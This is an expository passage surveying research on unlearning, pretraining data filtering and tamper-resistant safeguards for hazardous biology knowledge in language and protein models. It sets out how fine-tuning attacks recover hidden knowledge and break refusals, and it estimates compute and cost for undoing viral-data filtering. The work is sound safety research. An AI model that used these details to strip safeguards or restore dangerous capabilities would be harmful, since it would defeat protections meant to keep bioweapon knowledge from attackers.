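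In contrast, when Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, not far above what guessing would give, though it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make the facts easier to remove. Some unlearning benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether those facts can be removed, so success on them may not carry over to virology that a model learned in pretraining.

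A low recovery rate on this test wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different way, so that recovering some facts wouldn't recover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which nobody can split into independent facts. But the high recovery rates it has found are strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, and other work supports this conclusion. Łucki and colleagues tested models unlearned on WMDP against a range of attacks and concluded that current methods largely obscure hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it.

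### Why fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in place

None of the loss functions above measures whether knowledge is still in the weights. Gradient difference and NPO measure the probability of certain passages, and RMU measures activations at one layer. Many settings of the weights score well on either measure, including settings that keep the knowledge and block its use. Training starts from a model that has the knowledge and changes it in small steps, so it is likely to reach a setting that blocks the knowledge before one that removes it.

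Lee and colleagues show this with an idealised form of unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is the most any output-based method could achieve. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies produced nearly the same outputs, but only the bilingual model had kept Korean in its weights.

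The speed of unlearning also suggests that it hides knowledge rather than removing it. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model for 1,000 steps on the four basic operations. They then unlearned multiplication and division by training the model to spread its guesses evenly on such problems, a method they call MaxEnt. Within ten steps, its accuracy on these problems fell from 87% to 1%. Ten steps probably didn't remove everything the model had learned about multiplication, and the skill returned quickly with retraining.

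Something similar seems to happen in RMU. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model adds to its own activations when it detects a hazardous context. If so, an RMU model has learned to recognise virology and disrupt its own processing, which requires it to retain some knowledge of what virology looks like.

Deeb and Roger's test would be a better target for research agents than WMDP and MMLU scores, but it takes more compute because the tester has to fine-tune each candidate model several times with different settings.

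### When hiding is enough

Hiding knowledge may be enough for some developers. If a company keeps its weights closed, users can't retrain the model, so knowledge that no prompt brings out is effectively unavailable to them. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind. They suggest that a company that lets customers fine-tune its model should repeat the unlearning after the customer's training, before anyone uses the result. They also propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals, which would reduce the impact of unlearning's damage to neighbouring subjects.

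Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach, but they worry that nobody can measure this difficulty well. A developer can try a thousand prompts without success, and an attacker may still find one that works. If the information were removed, no prompt could recover it. Deeb and Roger note that people have already extracted hazardous information from RMU models through prompting alone.

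In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the original model untouched and insert small components, called adapters, that alter its activations. This is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can unlearn different subjects for different customers and easily reverse a mistake. The method does not protect an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can delete the adapters and recover the original model.

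### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Unlearning may fail to remove knowledge because it starts from weights that already contain it. One possible solution is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first unlearn a subject with an existing method and then distil the result into a student with random starting weights. In their language experiment, the student also trains on Korean text, but the teacher's predictions for that text are useless. The student therefore learns the teacher's English but not the Korean that remains hidden in the teacher.

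To test this, they retrained the models on the forgotten material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and kept the best result for the attacker. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The student of the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the student of the MaxEnt teacher. RMU had also harmed addition and subtraction more than MaxEnt had.

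Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining it. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly wipes the weights. Let θ_s be the weights after unlearning and N a set of random weights. The student starts from

θ = (1 − α) · θ_s + α · β · N

where α, between 0 and 1, is the degree of damage and β is the amount of noise. (These are not the α and β of the earlier formulas.) At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the setting that they used to compare UNDO with other methods, the student keeps 40% of the size of each weight and gets a little noise on top. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage makes the removal sturdier but takes longer to repair.

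At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

Those results come from models with 100 to 300 million parameters and from subjects that are easy to tell apart. Korean and English are much easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary virology, which share most of their vocabulary. The more realistic test used WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO again slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to too little training, since they distilled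 on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original corpus contained. They expect that a large developer could avoid the loss, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

The cost is easiest to justify when a developer already plans to distil, as many do to produce smaller models that are cheaper to run, because unlearning first would then add little. But this overlap means that research on unlearning could also help commercial development. An agent that found a way to repair a damaged student model with half the computing power would improve robust unlearning, and might also make commercial models cheaper to produce.

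### Where unlearning stands in 2026

Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning with a forget term and a retain term is still the mainstream approach, and that it still tends to harm general ability. To reduce this harm, they collect the model's activations on the retain set and find the directions that these activations hardly use. Their adapters can change activations only along those directions, so the model processes retain-set text almost as it did before. They report much better results than existing methods on WMDP and on TOFU, a benchmark that uses fictional authors.

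However, if the activations for the forget set lie entirely in directions that the retain set uses, no permitted change can affect them. Hazardous virology may come close to this case, because a model presumably represents it with many of the same concepts as vaccine research. The developer would then have to either let the adapters disturb some knowledge of ordinary biology or leave some hazardous knowledge in place.

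Barez and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow as the goal becomes more ambitious. Removing the effect of particular training records is relatively straightforward. Removing general knowledge is harder, since a model may have learned it from many documents, and removing knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. The hardest targets are abilities that come from combining several harmless skills, for which there may be no identifiable text to put in a forget set. Repeated unlearning makes the problem worse, because each round starts from a model that the previous round has already degraded.

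Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that changing a model's parameters doesn't by itself show that the removal succeeded. They want researchers to make more exact claims and to give evidence on six points: how much of the target's influence remains, whether unrelated information has changed, whether general ability has survived, whether the removal withstands attempts at recovery, whether it lasts through later updates, and whether the tests covered every place where the information might persist.

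The usual scores, WMDP and MMLU, cover the first three at best. The clearest benchmark for recovery is a model that never saw the material, the comparison Lee and colleagues used in their small experiments. For a full-size model, that comparison requires the second pretraining run that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

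## How does filtering training data keep a capability from forming?

Hazard filtering removes dangerous text before the first training run, so the model doesn't have to be retrained without it. A model that never trains on text about dual-use virology has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. How close a real filter comes to this depends on how well it separates hazardous documents from the rest.

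### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had to sort about 410 million web documents with little compute, so they began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To compile it, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extract scientific keywords from some 15,000 papers in the WMDP biology forget set and then confirm that each was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers. A text search then checks every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web data, go straight into the training set.

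The rest can go to a second stage, a classifier that takes context into account. O'Brien and colleagues trained it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small model for analysing text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier estimates how likely each part of a document is to be hazardous, and the filter drops the whole document if any part scores above 0.0105. When they raised this cut-off to 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the web documents.

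Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the web text and 9.36% from the final phase. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training.

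Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to training compute. About two-thirds of that was used by Llama models to label documents and write examples for the classifier, work that a developer could reuse for later models. Testing a filter takes far more compute than running it, because each test requires pretraining a new model. One model took O'Brien and colleagues about five days on 128 high-end chips. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, lists computing power, large datasets and access to a training pipeline as requirements for this kind of work. A research agent could try many unlearning methods on one finished model, but it would need a new training run for each filter.

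### Scores before tampering

O'Brien and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge in two ways. The first test used the WMDP biology questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The second measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, without showing them together, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

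| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

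*Results from O'Brien and colleagues, before any attempt to restore the knowledge.*

Both filtered models scored about as low as guessing when the options were hidden. They scored higher when they could see the options, probably because a model can rule out implausible answers without knowing the right one, though some hazardous knowledge may also have remained. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, both gained only about two points on WMDP, so lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the low scores.

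O'Brien and colleagues included the general tests to check that filtering left unrelated knowledge intact. The scores are also relevant to spillover, since a filtered model that did better on them might be more capable in general. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The weakly filtered model gained seven points on LAMBADA, but this is poor evidence of a general improvement, because LAMBADA scores seem to change easily (they rose even more after the multiple-choice training) and because the weak filter also replaced the documents it removed with scientific ones that the classifier had approved.

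Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model after training, did slightly better than filtering when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden. These scores alone give a developer little reason to prefer filtering, whose main advantage is that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for much longer.

O'Brien and colleagues also had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added these false versions to the filtered data in the final training phase. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the WMDP score. They suspect that the biological vocabulary in the false papers helped the model exploit patterns in the questions.

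### The harmless text that goes too

The blocklist catches about 98% of the hazardous papers in the test sets, but it also flags a lot of harmless text. To get more varied training examples for the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama to label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. Llama labeled only about 11% of them hazardous. If that sample is representative, nearly nine in ten of the web documents that both filters dropped were harmless.

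The classifier makes mistakes of its own. A random sample of documents that the weak filter removed from the final phase included:

- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19
- an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring

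None of this would help anyone make a pathogen. General scores hardly fell because web text is plentiful, and O'Brien and colleagues made up for the removed text by training on slightly more than one pass through the rest. A developer who is already running out of good text would lose more. Standard tests may also miss some of the damage, since a model that had read much less about the pandemic's economic and social effects could still do well on common-sense questions. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the lost text may affect behaviour in ways their benchmarks don't cover, but regard better classification as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

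### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting such text, from matching a list of dangerous names to giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules. They had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless examples. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A perfect detector scores 1.

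Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, and Chen and colleagues used that one. They pretrained one model on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered examples. At their chosen cut-off, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

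(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or harmless chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy.

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% and 50% of the score above guessing when the answer options were shown, and most or all of it when they were hidden. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model, described only as medium-sized, also had little hazardous knowledge. An experiment on a model that scores so close to guessing can show that filtering has an effect, but it provides little evidence about how well filtering would work on a model that scores 70% or more.

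Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recheck documents that the small model had flagged, which should have made the filter more precise. But the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they used to score the detectors. A detector's F1 score was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter, and they found the problem only by pretraining a model.

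### Filtering single tokens

Both experiments kept or dropped whole documents, but a dangerous passage may be only a few lines of a long, otherwise useful page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from short phrases scattered through English web pages.

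Rathi and Radford wanted models that knew no medicine but kept neighbouring subjects such as biology. A classifier might mark "angina" and "treated with nitroglycerin" as medical in the sentence "The mayor left early with angina, which her doctor treated with nitroglycerin, and the council postponed its vote." Rathi and Radford tested two ways of dealing with marked tokens.

The first is loss masking. In ordinary pretraining, every token contributes to the loss. With masking, the training program minimises

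L(θ) = sum over t of m_t · (−log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

where x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model reads "angina" but never learns to predict it. It still learns to predict "postponed its vote" with the full sentence in view, so it may pick up something about the medical words from their context.

The second method, removal, also replaces each marked token with a special placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the sentences.

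Either method wastes less text than dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of their corpus as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. Document filtering therefore discarded much ordinary text and still left medical text in many of the documents it kept.

The comparison used 521-million-parameter models trained with a range of cut-offs, so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology prediction.

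They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss outside medicine, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering. The methods differed more on open-ended questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but added several false causes. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with token removal produced a repetitive passage about cell division.

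### What a compute slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, and then estimate how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. If C is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_0 the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss, then

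slowdown = C / C_0

Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have medical losses of 4.0, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8, and that a filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a medical loss of 3.5. The filtered model is only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100. If the filter is precise, the filtered model's other abilities still match those of an unfiltered model trained with nearly 1,000 units.

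For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The first figure is best treated as a rough estimate. When developers balance model size and data optimally, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so an unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the compute would have about 20 million parameters. The smallest model Rathi and Radford report on is much larger, at 61 million. The slowdown measures text prediction, so it doesn't mean that a person would need 7,000 times as long to get medical help from the model.

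The slowdown grew with model size. Loss usually falls with compute C as k · C^(−a), and Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for medical text in filtered models. If that exponent is b, setting the two losses equal gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − b/a). If b were half of a, for example, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. Medical knowledge still improves as filtered models grow, but it falls further behind that of unfiltered models.

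If this trend continued, filtering would work best on the large models that cause the most concern. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is small by current standards, as is the largest from O'Brien and colleagues, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown was about a tenth as large. A developer who finds hazardous text halfway through pretraining therefore can't recover most of the benefit by filtering the remaining data.

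### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's best classifier, a small language model they built for the purpose, disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its labels at random and trained more models. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and this loss of effectiveness levelled off only when the labels were already poor.

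A developer can compensate for an inaccurate filter by lowering its cut-off, which removes nearly all the medical text but also more of the harmless text. A larger model can still learn the other subjects from what remains because it needs fewer examples. O'Brien and colleagues similarly erred on the side of removing too much. Filtering this way reduces the model's general ability somewhat, which the developer can offset with a larger training run. A filter that takes little compute to run can therefore add a lot of compute to training if it is inaccurate.

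Good labels may be harder to obtain for the most capable models. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far stronger than the ones they were training, but a company building the strongest model in the world would have to use labels from weaker ones. The classifiers also look for text about a subject, which may not be the text that makes a model better at it. An innocuous-looking passage on laboratory technique might contribute more to a dangerous ability than a news story about an outbreak.

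Neither medical knowledge nor WMDP is a very good proxy for dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford chose medicine, a broad subject they could define through exam questions, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. WMDP is more closely related to those abilities, but it tests facts, and a model that lacks them might still help someone plan an experiment or solve problems in a laboratory.

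### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Filtering could make a model harder to control. A developer may want the model to decline questions about pathogens, but a model that knows nothing about them might not recognise such a question. Research on offensive language gives some reason for concern, since models that saw less of it in pretraining can be worse at identifying it and harder to train to avoid it.

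Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new questions, the token-removal model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

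One suggested explanation is that a model learning to refuse a removed subject only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are offensive in context. However, classifiers applied to the activations of small token-filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse the whole removed subject, but would struggle to make it refuse one part and respond differently to another.

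O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensity. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found them only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. These models were also more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues argue that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to produce an insult or agree to a bad request. If they are right, filtering works much better against hazardous virology knowledge than against rudeness or deception.

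### What developers disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements up to 2025 and found that no developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how it did so, how much it removed or how it checked the result.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering for a new language model. The developer removed duplicate text so that the model would memorise less of it, and filtered out sexual content and personal information. It plans to use filters tailored to individual harms in future training. A company that says it "filters its pretraining data for safety" may therefore be doing something quite different from removing hazardous biology.

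O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, because a ready-made collection of hazardous text would be useful to an attacker. Companies may also regard the make-up of their training data as a trade secret. A developer could still publish the share of text it removed or the model's scores with and without the filter, though comparing scores requires an unfiltered model.

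Developers may be more willing to filter if they don't have to give up the knowledge altogether. A company could keep a more knowledgeable version for vetted users, as Li and colleagues propose for unlearned models. Rathi and Radford suggest making this version by training the filtered model on the missing material. Because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, they expect this to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. That would make filtering more acceptable to a company with customers in medicine or vaccine research, provided it keeps the second model's weights closed.

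## How long do these safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Once a developer publishes a filtered model's weights, anyone can train the model on the kind of text the filter removed. No safeguard can stop an attacker who is willing to pretrain a new model, so tests of tamper resistance assume the attacker has far less compute and data, and measure how much of that the attacker needs to defeat the safeguard.

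### Safeguards added after training

Circuit breaking, like RMU, changes the activations of a finished model. The developer attaches small trainable adapters to several layers and trains them with two aims. On the retain set, the activations should stay as they were. On the forget set, they should become orthogonal to the original ones, which means that

h_θ(x) · h_0(x) = 0

where h_θ(x) and h_0(x) are again the new and the original activations for the text x. RMU pulls all hazardous text towards one meaningless point, whereas circuit breaking accepts any activations at right angles to the originals. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking because an earlier benchmark had found it the most tamper-resistant method available.

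At each training step, latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that would bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Researchers hope this also suppresses abilities that don't show in ordinary use. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining it with circuit breaking worked about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though the combination tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

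Neither method simulates the attacker's fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced one that does, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and trains it in two nested loops:

1. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
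2. The outer loop measures how much hazardous knowledge the copy has recovered, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times. If attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack on θ, TAR minimises

L(θ) = λ_1 · average of T(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ_2 · R(θ)

where T is high when the attack has succeeded, R is high when the model has lost other knowledge, and λ_1 and λ_2 set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It works out which change would make the attacked copy worse and applies that change to the original.

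The choice of T was crucial. When T rewarded the model for giving hazardous text a low probability, the model learned to sharply raise the attacker's loss in the first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when T rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible tokens. The model eventually learned to hold back the simulated attacker at every step.

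They then tested the model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Safeguard on Llama 3 8B | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

*Results from Tamirisa and colleagues, averaged over all attacks. General knowledge is the MMLU score without subjects related to biosecurity.*

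By these figures, TAR still blocked most of the knowledge after attacks that restored nearly all of it in the RMU model. But it also lowered general knowledge by 12.6 points, and by 10.6 points on average across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Some attacks still worked. A version meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, prompts designed to get around the safeguard succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

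### When other teams attack

TAR did worse when other researchers tested it. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because training with it takes a lot of compute and easily goes wrong. They cite two earlier evaluations in which models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, produced less fluent text and lost unrelated abilities.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested it and other safeguards under the same rules. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published safeguards, including TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by no more than a tenth. They needed this limit because some attacks produce a model that complies with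 every request but can do very little. Without the limit, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's highest score under attack from 0.88 to 0.76. Even before any attack, though, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced average harmfulness slightly on one and had no effect on the others.

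The strength of the attack made a large difference. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened attack, and one reduced harmfulness on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model. They also cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last several hundred when other teams attack them.

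TamperBench provides less evidence about models that lack the relevant knowledge, because Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models would still refuse. Fine-tuning should take longer to undo data filtering than to remove refusals, since a filtered model first has to learn the subject, while a model that has lost its refusals can answer from what it already knows.

### Ten thousand steps against a filtered model

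O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, four times for each model. They used more steps and more distinct examples than any comparable study they found. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. They were the most resistant in every test but one, in which the attack disturbed the model's activations directly and the prompt included the answer options.

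The difference was clearest with harmless training, when O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with encyclopedia articles instead of biology papers. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge didn't increase, but circuit breaking rapidly stopped working. This fits the evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. Any training that changes the weights can disturb whatever blocks the knowledge, but encyclopedia articles on other subjects can't teach a filtered model the virology it never learned. A customer could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to ordinary work.

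The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so the result doesn't show whether the models would resist further training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result as the amount of fine-tuning that restores the lost performance. The attack's 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

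Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning in much smaller models. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model, the one with loss masking three times as many, and the document-filtered model only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents but found a larger advantage, so its size seems to depend heavily on the subject, the filter and the test of recovery.

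*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. Two models can give the same answers and contain the same information but respond differently to fine-tuning, because the same small change to the weights affects their outputs differently. The paper claims that rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in a different form can easily reproduce the apparent tamper resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. If so, slow relearning is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems, and an attacker might be able to avoid some of the delay. The claim is recent and concerns one set of models, so it doesn't yet overturn the comparison with circuit breaking. But it is a reason not to treat the number of fine-tuning steps as a fixed property of a filter.

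Even perfect filtering provides limited tamper resistance. A model that has never seen virology still knows English, chemistry and how to learn from a scientific paper, so an attacker only has to teach it the missing subject. To last longer, a safeguard has to make the subject harder to learn, as TAR was meant to do. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining, and measures success by how much more fine-tuning the model withstands than a filtered one.

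### Protein models without viruses

The most detailed evidence on what it takes to undo data filtering comes from protein language models rather than chatbots. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by predicting hidden letters in millions of such strings. Researchers use them to estimate, for example, how a mutation would affect a protein. The models are small compared with chatbots, and developers typically release their weights. Some developers already leave viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

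Maiwald and colleagues tested that safeguard on ESM-2, a widely used design, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the nearly 50 million sequences. The next removed only the viral proteins (0.9%), and two narrower filters removed only proteins from virus families that infect organisms with complex cells (0.26%) or humans (0.11%). Because of cost, they trained the largest model only on the full data and on the data left by each of the two widest filters.

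They measured three abilities:

- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** The filtered models did worse on viral proteins at every size, and the gap grew with each increase in size. On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The measure here is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results. Removing viral proteins lowered it for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no statistically significant change in smaller models.
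- **Predicting which distant parts of a protein touch.** Precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

The gap grew because unfiltered models gained more from scale. From the smallest model to the largest, the mutation score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so the filtered models got only 36% of the improvement, compared with 99% for other proteins. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medical text, which makes it more likely that filtering removes more capability from larger models.

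On the third task, the filtered models at 650 million and 3 billion parameters were also 0.6 to 0.7 points better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered ones. Removing one subject may have directly helped a little with the others. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

The losses varied widely across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the decline in the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids. The mutation score barely changed for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A filter can therefore considerably lower average performance on viral proteins while making little difference for a particular virus that worries biosecurity experts.

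Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They counted the computing in exaFLOPs, units of 10^18 arithmetic operations, and converted it to the rental price of an H100, a high-end AI chip. Assuming that the chip runs at 34% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and costs $4 an hour, the most expensive case comes to

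24 × 10^18 / (0.34 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 20 hours ≈ $79

| Parameters | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

*Recovery in predicting hidden amino acids, from Maiwald and colleagues. The costs below 3 billion parameters use the same conversion.*

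Mutation prediction recovered with less compute, between 4.8 and 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model, though not fully in every laboratory data set. The recovered models became slightly worse on other proteins, but an attacker would hardly notice. At 650 million parameters, loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins closed.

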